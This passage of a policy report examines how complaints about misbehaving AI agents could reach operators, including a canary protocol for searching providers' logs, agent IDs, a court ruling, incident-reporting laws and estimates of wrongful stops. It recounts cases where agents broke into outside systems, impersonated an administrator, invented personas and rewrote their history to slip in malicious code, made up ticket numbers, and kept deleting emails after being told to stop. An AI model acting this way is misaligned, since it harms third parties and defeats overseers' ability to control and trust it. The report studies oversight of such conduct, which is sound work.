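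Shambaugh could see the agent's GitHub account and everything it had posted, but none of it identified the operator. GitHub could suspend the account, and whoever hosted the blog could remove the post, but the agent might have continued under another name. Someone claiming to be the operator later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had switched between several providers' models, so that no one company saw everything it did. If so, a complaint to one provider would have reached a company with only part of the evidence, and the agent could have carried on with another company's model after being cut off.

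### Two investigations of the same agents

A company with its own security team can have the same problem. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to CTech. Hugging Face detected it with monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and told law enforcement. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had used AI to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 logged events, but it still did not know which model the agents ran on or whether a commercial provider hosted it. It therefore couldn't tell whether any provider had logs to search.

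The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using them to test how well its models could hack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outage on 4 July had already led OpenAI to discover that agents had compromised one of its internal systems. OpenAI resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, but nothing yet suggested a link with Hugging Face.

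The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations came together on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruders had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also contained the same outsider's account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day. Until then, Hugging Face's report to law enforcement concerned an unknown attacker (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

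OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the team had noticed activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the company did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event.

Few complaints will start from such favourable conditions. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, both companies had security staff, and they already did business with each other. Hugging Face could also close the weakness, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines without knowing who was responsible. But it couldn't stop the agents at their source, and on 19 July some of OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Even after the match, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down all work with that family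 of models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### Searching the provider's logs

The credentials linked the two investigations because the same unusual strings appeared in both companies' records. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link on purpose. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. That body works out what the agent reads and places a distinctive signal there, which the researchers call a *canary*. The simplest kind is a random reference code.
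2. The authorised body records when the agent read the signal. It sends the signal, with a narrow time window around that moment, to every participating model provider.
3. Each provider searches the text that its model received in every session active during the window. The provider does this itself, so the authorised body never sees other customers' conversations.
4. A provider that finds a match also finds the account behind the session. It can act against that account itself or pass the result on for an investigation.

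The operator doesn't have to cooperate, and the provider keeps the request secret from the operator. Suppose the retention agent is still writing to the woman who received fourteen messages. The messaging platform's abuse team could ask her to reply "Please look at case 4M9T2R". Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active in the window, the chance that any of them contained the same code would be about one in 218,000.

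The complainant may not need to write anything new. According to Chocron and colleagues, any stretch of the agent's input can serve as the signal if it is long enough and unique within the window. A sentence from one of her earlier replies would work if the platform knows when the agent received it and the provider still has its logs. A complaint form for agents should therefore ask for the exact text and time of the complainant's messages to the agent, as well as the agent's replies.

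If she never replied, the provider could search its model's outputs for the text of the fourteen messages. The protocol doesn't include this search, which would fail if the operator's software had reworded the messages. Public text is also less useful than a private reply for identifying an agent. Many agents could have read Shambaugh's comments on GitHub in the same minute, so a match would not show which of them had written the blog post.

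Some agents never accept incoming messages. The authorised body then has to predict which site or person the agent will visit next and put the signal there. A wrong prediction produces no match, so it wastes time but does not incriminate anyone.

### How well the search works

For operators who are not trying to hide, the exact codes worked almost perfectly. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put in a conversation and every random identifier they put in a test server's responses. Getting the code into the model's input is harder, because an operator's software may shorten a web page before the model sees it. Simple page-cleaning tools kept almost all of the best-performing visible codes. When a language model extracted the page's content instead, each of those codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

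Ordinary processing, such as transcribing a phone call or summarising a long conversation, can also remove a code. For these cases the researchers use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. A single property, such as a caller's anger, is not distinctive, but a particular combination of five in a narrow time window can be. The provider checks for the properties with a small classifier and reports a match when it finds enough of them. The table shows results with five properties and no attempt at evasion.

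| What the agent read | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a mistaken match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 matches. A provider that suspended every match would stop about 150 unrelated agents to catch one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review.

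Repeating the test with a different combination would shorten the list. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, about two of the 10,000 unrelated conversations would match in both rounds, and the right one would have about a 93% chance of doing so. The real list would probably be longer because the errors probably aren't fully independent. A conversation with an unusually emotional customer, for example, could match many combinations.

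The researchers ran these tests on artificial conversations, stored web pages and custom security exercises, not on a provider's live logs. In the web and security tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, so some of the apparent success may come from the classifier having more text.

### Agents the search cannot reach

The protocol covers only agents that call a model on someone else's servers, including open, downloadable models that a company runs for its customers. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has logs or can receive the signal. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyse the July intrusion, because the safety filters on commercial models could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack data. Running a model privately can have a legitimate purpose, so forbidding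 it would be a poor way to make agents traceable.

A victim usually can't tell which kind of agent it is dealing with. Hugging Face could not rule out either kind on 16 July. A request would have to go to every provider, and an empty result could mean that the agent ran on a private model, that its provider didn't take part, or that the signal never reached the model. A search limited to customers' sessions would also have missed the July agents, which were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

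The search finds an account, which may not belong to the person at fault. In the earlier example, 200 subscription businesses ran a vendor's template through one account. A match would lead to the vendor, who would still have to work out which business sent the fourteen messages. The provider could help by looking at the matching session's instructions before acting against the whole account.

Somebody also has to decide which bodies are authorised to make requests. If only the police could make them, a woman with fourteen rude messages would probably never get a search. If every platform could, providers would receive many more weak requests, and a dishonest platform could use its requests to identify its rivals' operators. Chocron and colleagues want providers to limit the number of requests, log them for audit and check that each has a legitimate basis.

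### Identifiers for agents

An alternative is to give the agent an identity before anything goes wrong. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the central step *identity binding*. Someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its driver. An *agent ID* holds information about one running copy of an agent, which could include the identity link and certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent may use.

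With such an ID, the woman could report the agent by number, and nobody would have to search logs within a narrow window. IDs could also cover agents that run on private models, which the log search can't reach. But an ID helps only if the operator uses one and the other party recognises it. Careless operators might accept an ID if their software came with one. Malicious operators would have little reason to unless platforms refused agents without one, and that refusal would also shut out honest operators who had not yet adopted IDs.

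Adoption has been limited. In 2025 OpenAI began cryptographically signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that websites could check that they came from OpenAI. Visa announced a similar scheme in October 2025 that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents. Such a signature identifies the company to contact, but not the customer who gave the instructions. In 2026 Chocron and colleagues wrote that victims, platforms and model providers still had no technical means of linking an agent's behaviour to its operator.

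IDs also reduce privacy. A person might have a good reason to run an agent anonymously, such as collecting evidence about an employer. A public ID would let anyone the agent annoyed find its operator, and some people would file complaints just to learn the name. Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. An ID could show only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name and releases it to authorised parties. The intermediary's list of who runs which agents would, however, be valuable to hackers and to governments that want to find their critics.

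Searching logs collects less data than registration, because nobody registers in advance and the provider already has the records. Under either system, a provider can warn or suspend an operator without telling the complainant who the operator is. In copyright, a user who contests a removal by counter-notice has to give a name and address, which go to the complainant. A reporting law for agents would protect operators better if it let providers stop an agent without naming its operator, and required a court order to disclose the name.

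### Who visits a website when an agent does?

Finding the company behind an agent doesn't settle whether that company is accountable for what the agent does. The Ninth Circuit considered part of this question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon while logged in as the user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, alleging that the Assistant shopped this way without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

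On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

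On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's latest request on 10 September, so the ruling stands.

The court ruled only on the two anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. It also indicated that the answer could change for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Many agents work the second way. So two agents that behaved identically on Amazon could leave different companies responsible, depending on which computer sent the requests.

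Under the ruling, an anti-hacking complaint about the Assistant would target individual users rather than the company, which could change the software for everyone. The court was also uneasy about targeting users, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary users criminally liable. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman worries that websites will respond by adding contractual barriers that people breach without knowing it. EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the decision because large companies have used the CFAA against people who build helpful tools.

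Amazon has nearly the reverse of the woman's problem. It knows which customer is logged in but may not know whether a person or an agent is clicking. If agents carried IDs, Amazon could recognize them and block them all at once, including ones its customers like. Makers of shopping agents therefore have a commercial reason as well as a privacy reason to resist identifiers.

The ruling also gives a company like Perplexity less reason to act on complaints. Together with the Supreme Court's March decision in favor of the internet provider Cox, it reduces the risk of ignoring reports about how customers use a company's product, at least under these laws.

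### Sites that host models

When an operator runs its own model, the nearest intermediary may be the site where the operator downloaded it. A takedown request to that site is much like a copyright notice, because it can identify a file at a specific address. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied three of these sites, Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024). They note that a model is hard to moderate because it can contain unlawful content and also be an open-ended tool. A reviewer can't always judge a model by looking at it, as they would a picture, because its harm may depend on what someone asks it to do.

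The sites have responded with licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on who can download a model, automated checks and openly developed policies. These measures make sense for a model built to produce fake nudes of a particular person, because the file itself is harmful. They work poorly against the retention agent. If its operator had used a general model from Hugging Face, removing the model would not stop the agent, which already has a copy. It would stop other people from downloading the model, though they had done nothing wrong. GitHub's removal of 8,100 repositories over leaked code similarly punished many users for something that one of them did.

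A hosting site that also runs the model for customers has the powers of a model provider. It can close one customer's account without removing the model file for everyone else.

### Where the notice should go

The possible recipients differ in what they know and what they can stop:

| Recipient | Evidence it holds | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform where the agent acted | The agent's messages and account there | That account | The same agent elsewhere |
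| Operator | The agent's instructions and any records its software keeps | The whole agent | – |
| Model provider | Inputs and outputs of its model, with the account | Any agent using that account | An agent that moves to another model |
| Maker of the agent software | Depends on the design | Its service, for one user or for all | Copies that run without its servers |
| Model-hosting site | The model file and its uploader | New downloads | Copies that operators already have |

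The operator is the best recipient if it is known and honest, since only the operator can correct a bad instruction while leaving the rest of the agent working. But the retention agent's operator profits from fewer cancellations, so it should not be the only one to receive the complaint.

The platform is usually the best place to start. The woman can find it without technical help, it already has the messages, and it can block the agent from writing to her without affecting the other 4,999 customers. It can also forward her complaint to the operator and act as the authorised body that asks model providers to search their logs. If the agent writes by ordinary email, the service that sent the messages could do much of this, and the emails' technical headers usually identify that service.

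The platform should send providers a request to search, which is safer than a request to stop the agent. In the earlier example, a false complaint sent to twelve companies had a 46% chance of stopping an agent somewhere, because any one of them might wrongly act on it. If the platform instead sends the twelve a random code and a time window, normally at most one finds a match, and the others have no account to act against. The company with the match can read the session before deciding what to do. A false complaint would still lead to a search, but the complainant would also have supplied the text that lets the provider check the story.

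This route depends on providers answering promptly. While the woman's platform waited for an answer, the harassment could continue on other platforms and the logs could expire. A law could require providers to preserve a matching session as soon as they receive a request, even if they take longer to decide what to do about the agent. This would take some storage and would not burden the operator.

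The search would not cover agents that run on private models. The platform could still close their accounts, and a company that rents out the computers they run on could switch off the right ones if someone could show which they were. If the operator owns the computers, the platform may be the only company that can act on the notice, and closing the account would not stop the operator from opening another.

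## Which misbehaviour would reports miss?

Even a well-addressed notice depends on somebody sending it. For that to happen, a person has to:

1. notice that something went wrong;
2. recognise that an AI agent did it;
3. think that reporting it is worth the trouble;
4. find a channel that accepts the complaint;
5. have some evidence to attach.

The losses at these steps multiply. Suppose an agent wrongs 1,000 people. If 600 notice, 300 of them suspect an agent, 60 of those think it worth reporting, 30 of those find the right form and 15 of those still have the messages, 15 complaints arrive. A form that everyone could find would raise that only to 30, because 940 people would have dropped out before looking for one.

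### Break-ins that the victims did not see

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At the portal, it got the server to run its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

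Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the breach from OpenAI. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

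Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during a hacking exercise run by the testing firm Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise used a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that Gemini had internet access by mistake. It guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public code repository in the other two, and stopped when it found the companies were real. Irregular says it told the labs involved in late July. Google says it contacted the affected companies, but it told the public only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story.

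In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that models it was testing had got into three outside companies undetected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026).

A complaints system would have received no reports while the victims were unaware of what had happened. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, but few small firms have comparable monitoring, so reports of intrusions would come mostly from the victims best able to protect themselves.

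The known cases became public because a developer went looking or a journalist asked, so they are also a poor guide to how many there are. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes (cited in Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*). Many of those episodes may have affected nobody outside the companies.

### Agents that look like spam, or like people

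In May 2026, AI agents working on timed tasks began leaving answers for one another on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the posts started on 24 May, and a moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Apart from a last burst in early July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

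The moderator noticed the problem within nine days. But many links on an abandoned wiki look like ordinary spam, which site owners delete without telling anyone. According to Reuters, outside researchers identified the agents only in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity.

Anyone who checked who was making the edits might have been misled, because from 26 May the agents put an administrator's name on some of them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes the researchers' finding that one account name matched the administrator's except for a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "e". A complaint about that account could easily have got the real administrator suspended.

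Moody also describes an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. It invented several people and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve malicious code for a public software project. When someone challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer might have reported a dishonest contributor, but had little reason to report an AI agent. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, first alerted the institute.

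A platform can avoid part of this problem by accepting complaints about any account and checking whether an agent runs it. That doesn't help when the agent deceives its own user, who may be the only witness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI testing organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so someone with access to the logs could have caught what the user missed.

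### Harms that are not worth a complaint

Suppose the retention agent overcharges each of its 5,000 customers by $2. The operator gains $10,000. If a customer values her time at $20 an hour, a ten-minute complaint takes $3.33 worth of it, more than even a certain refund of $2. There may be no notices because complaining isn't worth the time.

A case from early 2026 shows how a small harm can continue unreported. A user of Grok found that, for several months, it had been inventing review queues, ticket numbers and waiting times for suggested edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) includes the case in a collection of incidents that people described on X. Anyone else who received an invented ticket number would probably have waited, then forgotten about it.

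Harm can also be small in each place because it is spread across many. The agents left traces on dozens of websites, according to Willison, and volunteers kept finding more traces after the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Each site's owner saw only some unwanted edits.

Copyright notices are also biased towards complainants who can afford to look for violations, which is why enforcement firms and trade associations sent most of the 2013 takedown requests to Google's web search. An independent photographer whose pictures are on fifty blogs may never search for them.

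In 2008, the security researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online. They found that the complainant's incentive to get a site removed mattered more than the legal penalties or the tricks criminals used to keep it up. Banks lost money directly to sites that imitated them, and got those sites removed quickly. Sites with images of child sexual abuse, which almost every country bans, lasted much longer, partly because hotlines usually passed reports about foreign sites to other bodies instead of contacting the hosts.

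If an agent impersonated a bank, the bank's security team would probably report it within hours and keep calling until it stopped. The woman who got fourteen messages has less to gain from each call and nobody to call for her.

### Damage that a stop cannot undo

Some victims notice the harm immediately, but suspending the agent can no longer help them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how Claude Code ran a command that deleted a live system, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. In another case, Google's coding tool Antigravity was told to clear a cache but erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. A report could still protect other users if it reached the developer and led to a fix.

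Even a user who is watching an agent can fail to stop it from doing damage. An agent built on OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

Removing an agent's past output has limited value if the agent can produce more. On 19 June the wiki agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Removing pages one by one was never likely to work there, because the agents could replace each page with almost no effort. Copyright owners face a slower version of this problem when users upload a removed file again, because a copy at a new address usually needs a new notice.

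### Counting misbehaviour from posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory tries to count incidents from the outside. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who work at the centre, set out the method:

1. Software collects posts on X that mention AI, contain words suggesting deception or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.
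2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps doubtful ones.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest out of 9 for evidence of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursued a goal its users or developers did not want, or of related behaviour. Its instructions are to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.
4. Software groups posts about the same event, and only incidents with a score of at least 5 count.

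Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the number of items fell at each stage:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Only one incident scored 8, in which an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts and found that Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. They could not rule out doctored screenshots.

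For a report to pass the filter, the witness needs to use X, have a screenshot or a shared chat, and understand what the agent was supposed to do. Most of the examples come from people whose own agents disobeyed them. The woman with the fourteen messages could post a picture of them, but they would look like aggressive marketing, and the model would have good reason to score the post low.

The count of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 between 9 February and 12 March, while the number of posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this may reflect more misbehaviour or wider use of agents, but say that more attention and better reporting could also explain it. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the observatory's later figures as 158 incidents in June and 306 in July.

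The observatory recorded about 9.9 incidents a day in July, up from 5.3 in June but almost the same as the 10.0 a day in February and March. News outlets presented July as a sharp jump, but unless the observatory changed its method, the rate had roughly halved by June and then recovered. Use of agents probably did not halve in the spring, so some of the change must come from how many people were posting. The rate reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026).

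The count can be written as

$$C = N \times v,$$

where $N$ is the number of incidents that happened and $v$ is the share that someone noticed, posted with evidence and got through the filter. July's count was 1.94 times June's. If news of the Hugging Face break-in made people 50% more likely to notice and post an incident, the number of incidents rose by only about 29%, since 1.94 / 1.5 is 1.29. The observatory itself cautions that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

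PhoneArena reports more than 1,600 cases for 2026. DoNews gives 1,664 as the cumulative total to 9 August, which may include incidents from late 2025. Either way, the total probably covers only a small share of incidents, and the observatory is more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

### What companies must report themselves

Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents without waiting for a complaint. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare the main ones:

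| Law | Deadline for the developer | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Now |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Now |

According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the American definitions of a critical safety incident. Most items on California's list require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe. The list also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare, Gemini and wiki cases, and most of the year's reported break-ins exposed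 no personal data.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

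When a company has no duty to report something, it decides what to disclose. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had acted in good faith, and that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns on AI regulation, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory rules.

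A broader definition would have helped Australia only a little. OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August under a 15-day limit, two weeks before it sent its email, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit. Neither limit would have shortened the longest delay, which was the time before OpenAI found the breach. Under the state laws, reports also go to a government office, which would still have had to pass the warning on to Services Australia.

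These duties cover serious incidents inside a developer's own tests, which complaints miss because there may be no outside witness. They don't cover the subscription business, which develops no models and whose agent injures nobody. If it overcharged every customer by $2, neither the customers nor the developer would be likely to tell a regulator.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine older American industries collect reports, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. Eight of the nine have official or industry systems as well as independent databases. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because each sees a different part of the harm. Wei and Heim argue that AI harms may need similarly wide coverage. They also note that companies are reluctant to report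 their own failures to an agency that can fine them, so industries often use separate systems for learning and for punishment.

Having two sources also makes it possible to estimate what both miss. If a provider's monitoring finds $a$ misbehaving agents, complaints identify $b$, and $m$ agents are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}.$$

Suppose monitoring finds 200 misbehaving agents in a month, complaints identify 50, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring found a fifth of the agents that people complained about, so it probably found about a fifth of all misbehaving agents, which puts the total at about 1,000. The two lists together contain 240 agents, leaving about 760 that neither source caught. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, but flagrant misbehaviour is likely to appear on both lists, so the real number would probably be higher.

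## How many agents would be stopped wrongly, and which rules would change that?

The estimate of 760 uncaught agents concerned misbehaviour that neither complaints nor monitoring picked up. Stopping agents that did nothing wrong is the opposite error, and its size depends on what people report and how well someone checks it. No provider has published figures for complaints about agents, so a forecast has to start from assumptions. Every figure in this list is one:

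- A provider receives 10,000 reports in a month, each about a different agent.
- 30% of the reports are valid, meaning that the agent broke a rule.
- The provider reviews every report. Its reviewers stop 90% of the agents that broke a rule and 15% of those that did not.
- Each agent serves 200 people.

Of the 3,000 agents that broke a rule, the provider stops 2,700. It also stops 1,050 of the 7,000 that broke no rule, so 28% of its stops are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for better reports.

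| Valid reports | Violators stopped | Innocent agents stopped | Stops that are wrong | The same with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 1,050 | 28% | 70% |
| 60% | 5,400 | 600 | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 150 | 2% | 10% |

If $v$ is the valid share, $s$ the share of violators that reviewers stop and $f$ the share of innocent agents they stop, then

$$\frac{\text{wrongful stops}}{\text{rightful stops}} = \frac{1-v}{v} \times \frac{f}{s}.$$

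In the 30% case, this is 7/3 × 1/6, or about 0.39 wrongful stops for each rightful one. Equally careful reviewers can be wrong in 2% or 28% of their stops, depending only on which reports reach them. Rules about who may report change $v$, and rules about review change $f$ and $s$.

If a competitor adds 5,000 false reports to the 30% case, all against agents that broke no rule, the provider stops 1,800 innocent agents, which is 40% of its stops. At a cent per report, the competitor pays $50 to stop 750 of its rivals' agents.

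With 200 people per agent, the 1,050 wrongful stops cut off 210,000 people and the 1,800 cut off 360,000. The true figures could be much higher, because a few agents probably serve most of the users. Suppose one agent in 100 serves 10,000 people and the others serve about 100 each, which still averages about 200. If agents receive mistaken reports in proportion to their number of users, the average wrongly stopped agent serves about 5,000 people, and 1,050 wrongful stops would cut off more than five million.

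### The evidence for each input

The share of reports that are valid has the best support. REspect! im Netz, a German reporting office, takes complaints about online hate from anyone and has a legal team assess each one. Its *Ergebnisse der Tätigkeit als Trusted Flagger im Jahr 2025* (2026) lists 21,813 reports, of which the team found 4,677, or 21%, relevant under criminal law. The French hotline Point de Contact received 122,317 reports and classed 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). That is about 37%, though a single report can cover several pieces of content. In the 2013 sample of copyright requests to Google Image Search, 30% had no apparent problem.

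So 30% is realistic for a form that anyone can use. The figure was 63%, close to the middle case, after excluding one woman who sent half of the image-search sample. The 90% case fits professional copyright senders if we count only their plain errors.

Complaints about agents could be more or less accurate than the hotline reports. The hotlines judged reports against criminal law, and an agent can break a rule on repeated messages far more easily than it can commit a crime, so a larger share of complaints could be valid. But people may also blame an agent for something a person did.

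Nobody has measured anything like the 90% and 15% rates. If 30% of reports are valid, reviewers with those rates act on 37.5% of all reports. Under Germany's NetzDG, Twitter acted on 11% of complaints in early 2018 and YouTube on 27%, while Google's search engine granted 97.5% of copyright requests. If 30% of the complaints to Twitter were valid, it caught at most 37% of the illegal posts reported to it. Google granted at least 91% of the questionable requests. A provider that acted on reports as rarely as Twitter would leave most violators running, and one that granted them as often as Google would have almost no review.

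The assumption that each report concerns a different agent is probably wrong, and repeated reports make a wrongful stop more likely. If an innocent agent attracts four reports and the provider judges each one afresh, with an independent 15% chance of error, the provider has a 48% chance of stopping the agent. With ten reports, the chance is 80%. The provider could avoid this by keeping its earlier decision unless a new report contains new evidence. The figure of 200 people per agent is only a round number.

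### Why agents might not follow the copyright pattern

Logs could make reviews of agents more accurate than reviews of posts. A reviewer could check the logs to see whether the customer asked the retention agent to stop and what the agent wrote next, whereas judging a parody requires weighing a legal doctrine.

Chance can instead make a reviewer miss real misbehavior. Suppose the agent harasses people in one conversation out of 500. A reviewer without logs who runs 20 test conversations has a 4% chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 1,150 to have a 90% chance. An innocent agent could also misbehave in a test because the tester provoked it. The table shows how much the result for the 30% case changes under two invented sets of review rates.

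| Review | Violators stopped | Innocent agents stopped | Stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (90% and 15%) | 2,700 | 1,050 | 28% |
| With complete logs (95% and 5%) | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
| With tests only (50% and 30%) | 1,500 | 2,100 | 58% |

Access to logs matters as much here as doubling the share of valid reports, so a law requiring providers to keep logs and share them with reviewers would greatly reduce wrongful stops.

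### Vetted reporters

Under the DSA, notices from trusted flaggers get priority. National regulators appoint these flaggers for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, their notices should be more accurate than an average user's, but the platform still decides what to remove. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, counts 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers and private anti-piracy firms.

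The forecast depends on how flaggers check reports before sending them. REspect! im Netz sends Germany's federal police the reports that its legal team finds relevant. If the police confirm the suspicion and the post is still online, the organisation asks the platform to remove it. In 2025 this process reduced 21,813 public reports to 1,576 removal requests, and platforms granted 80% of those requests. They granted 85% of the requests about incitement to hatred but only 51% of those about insults to politicians, which take more judgement.

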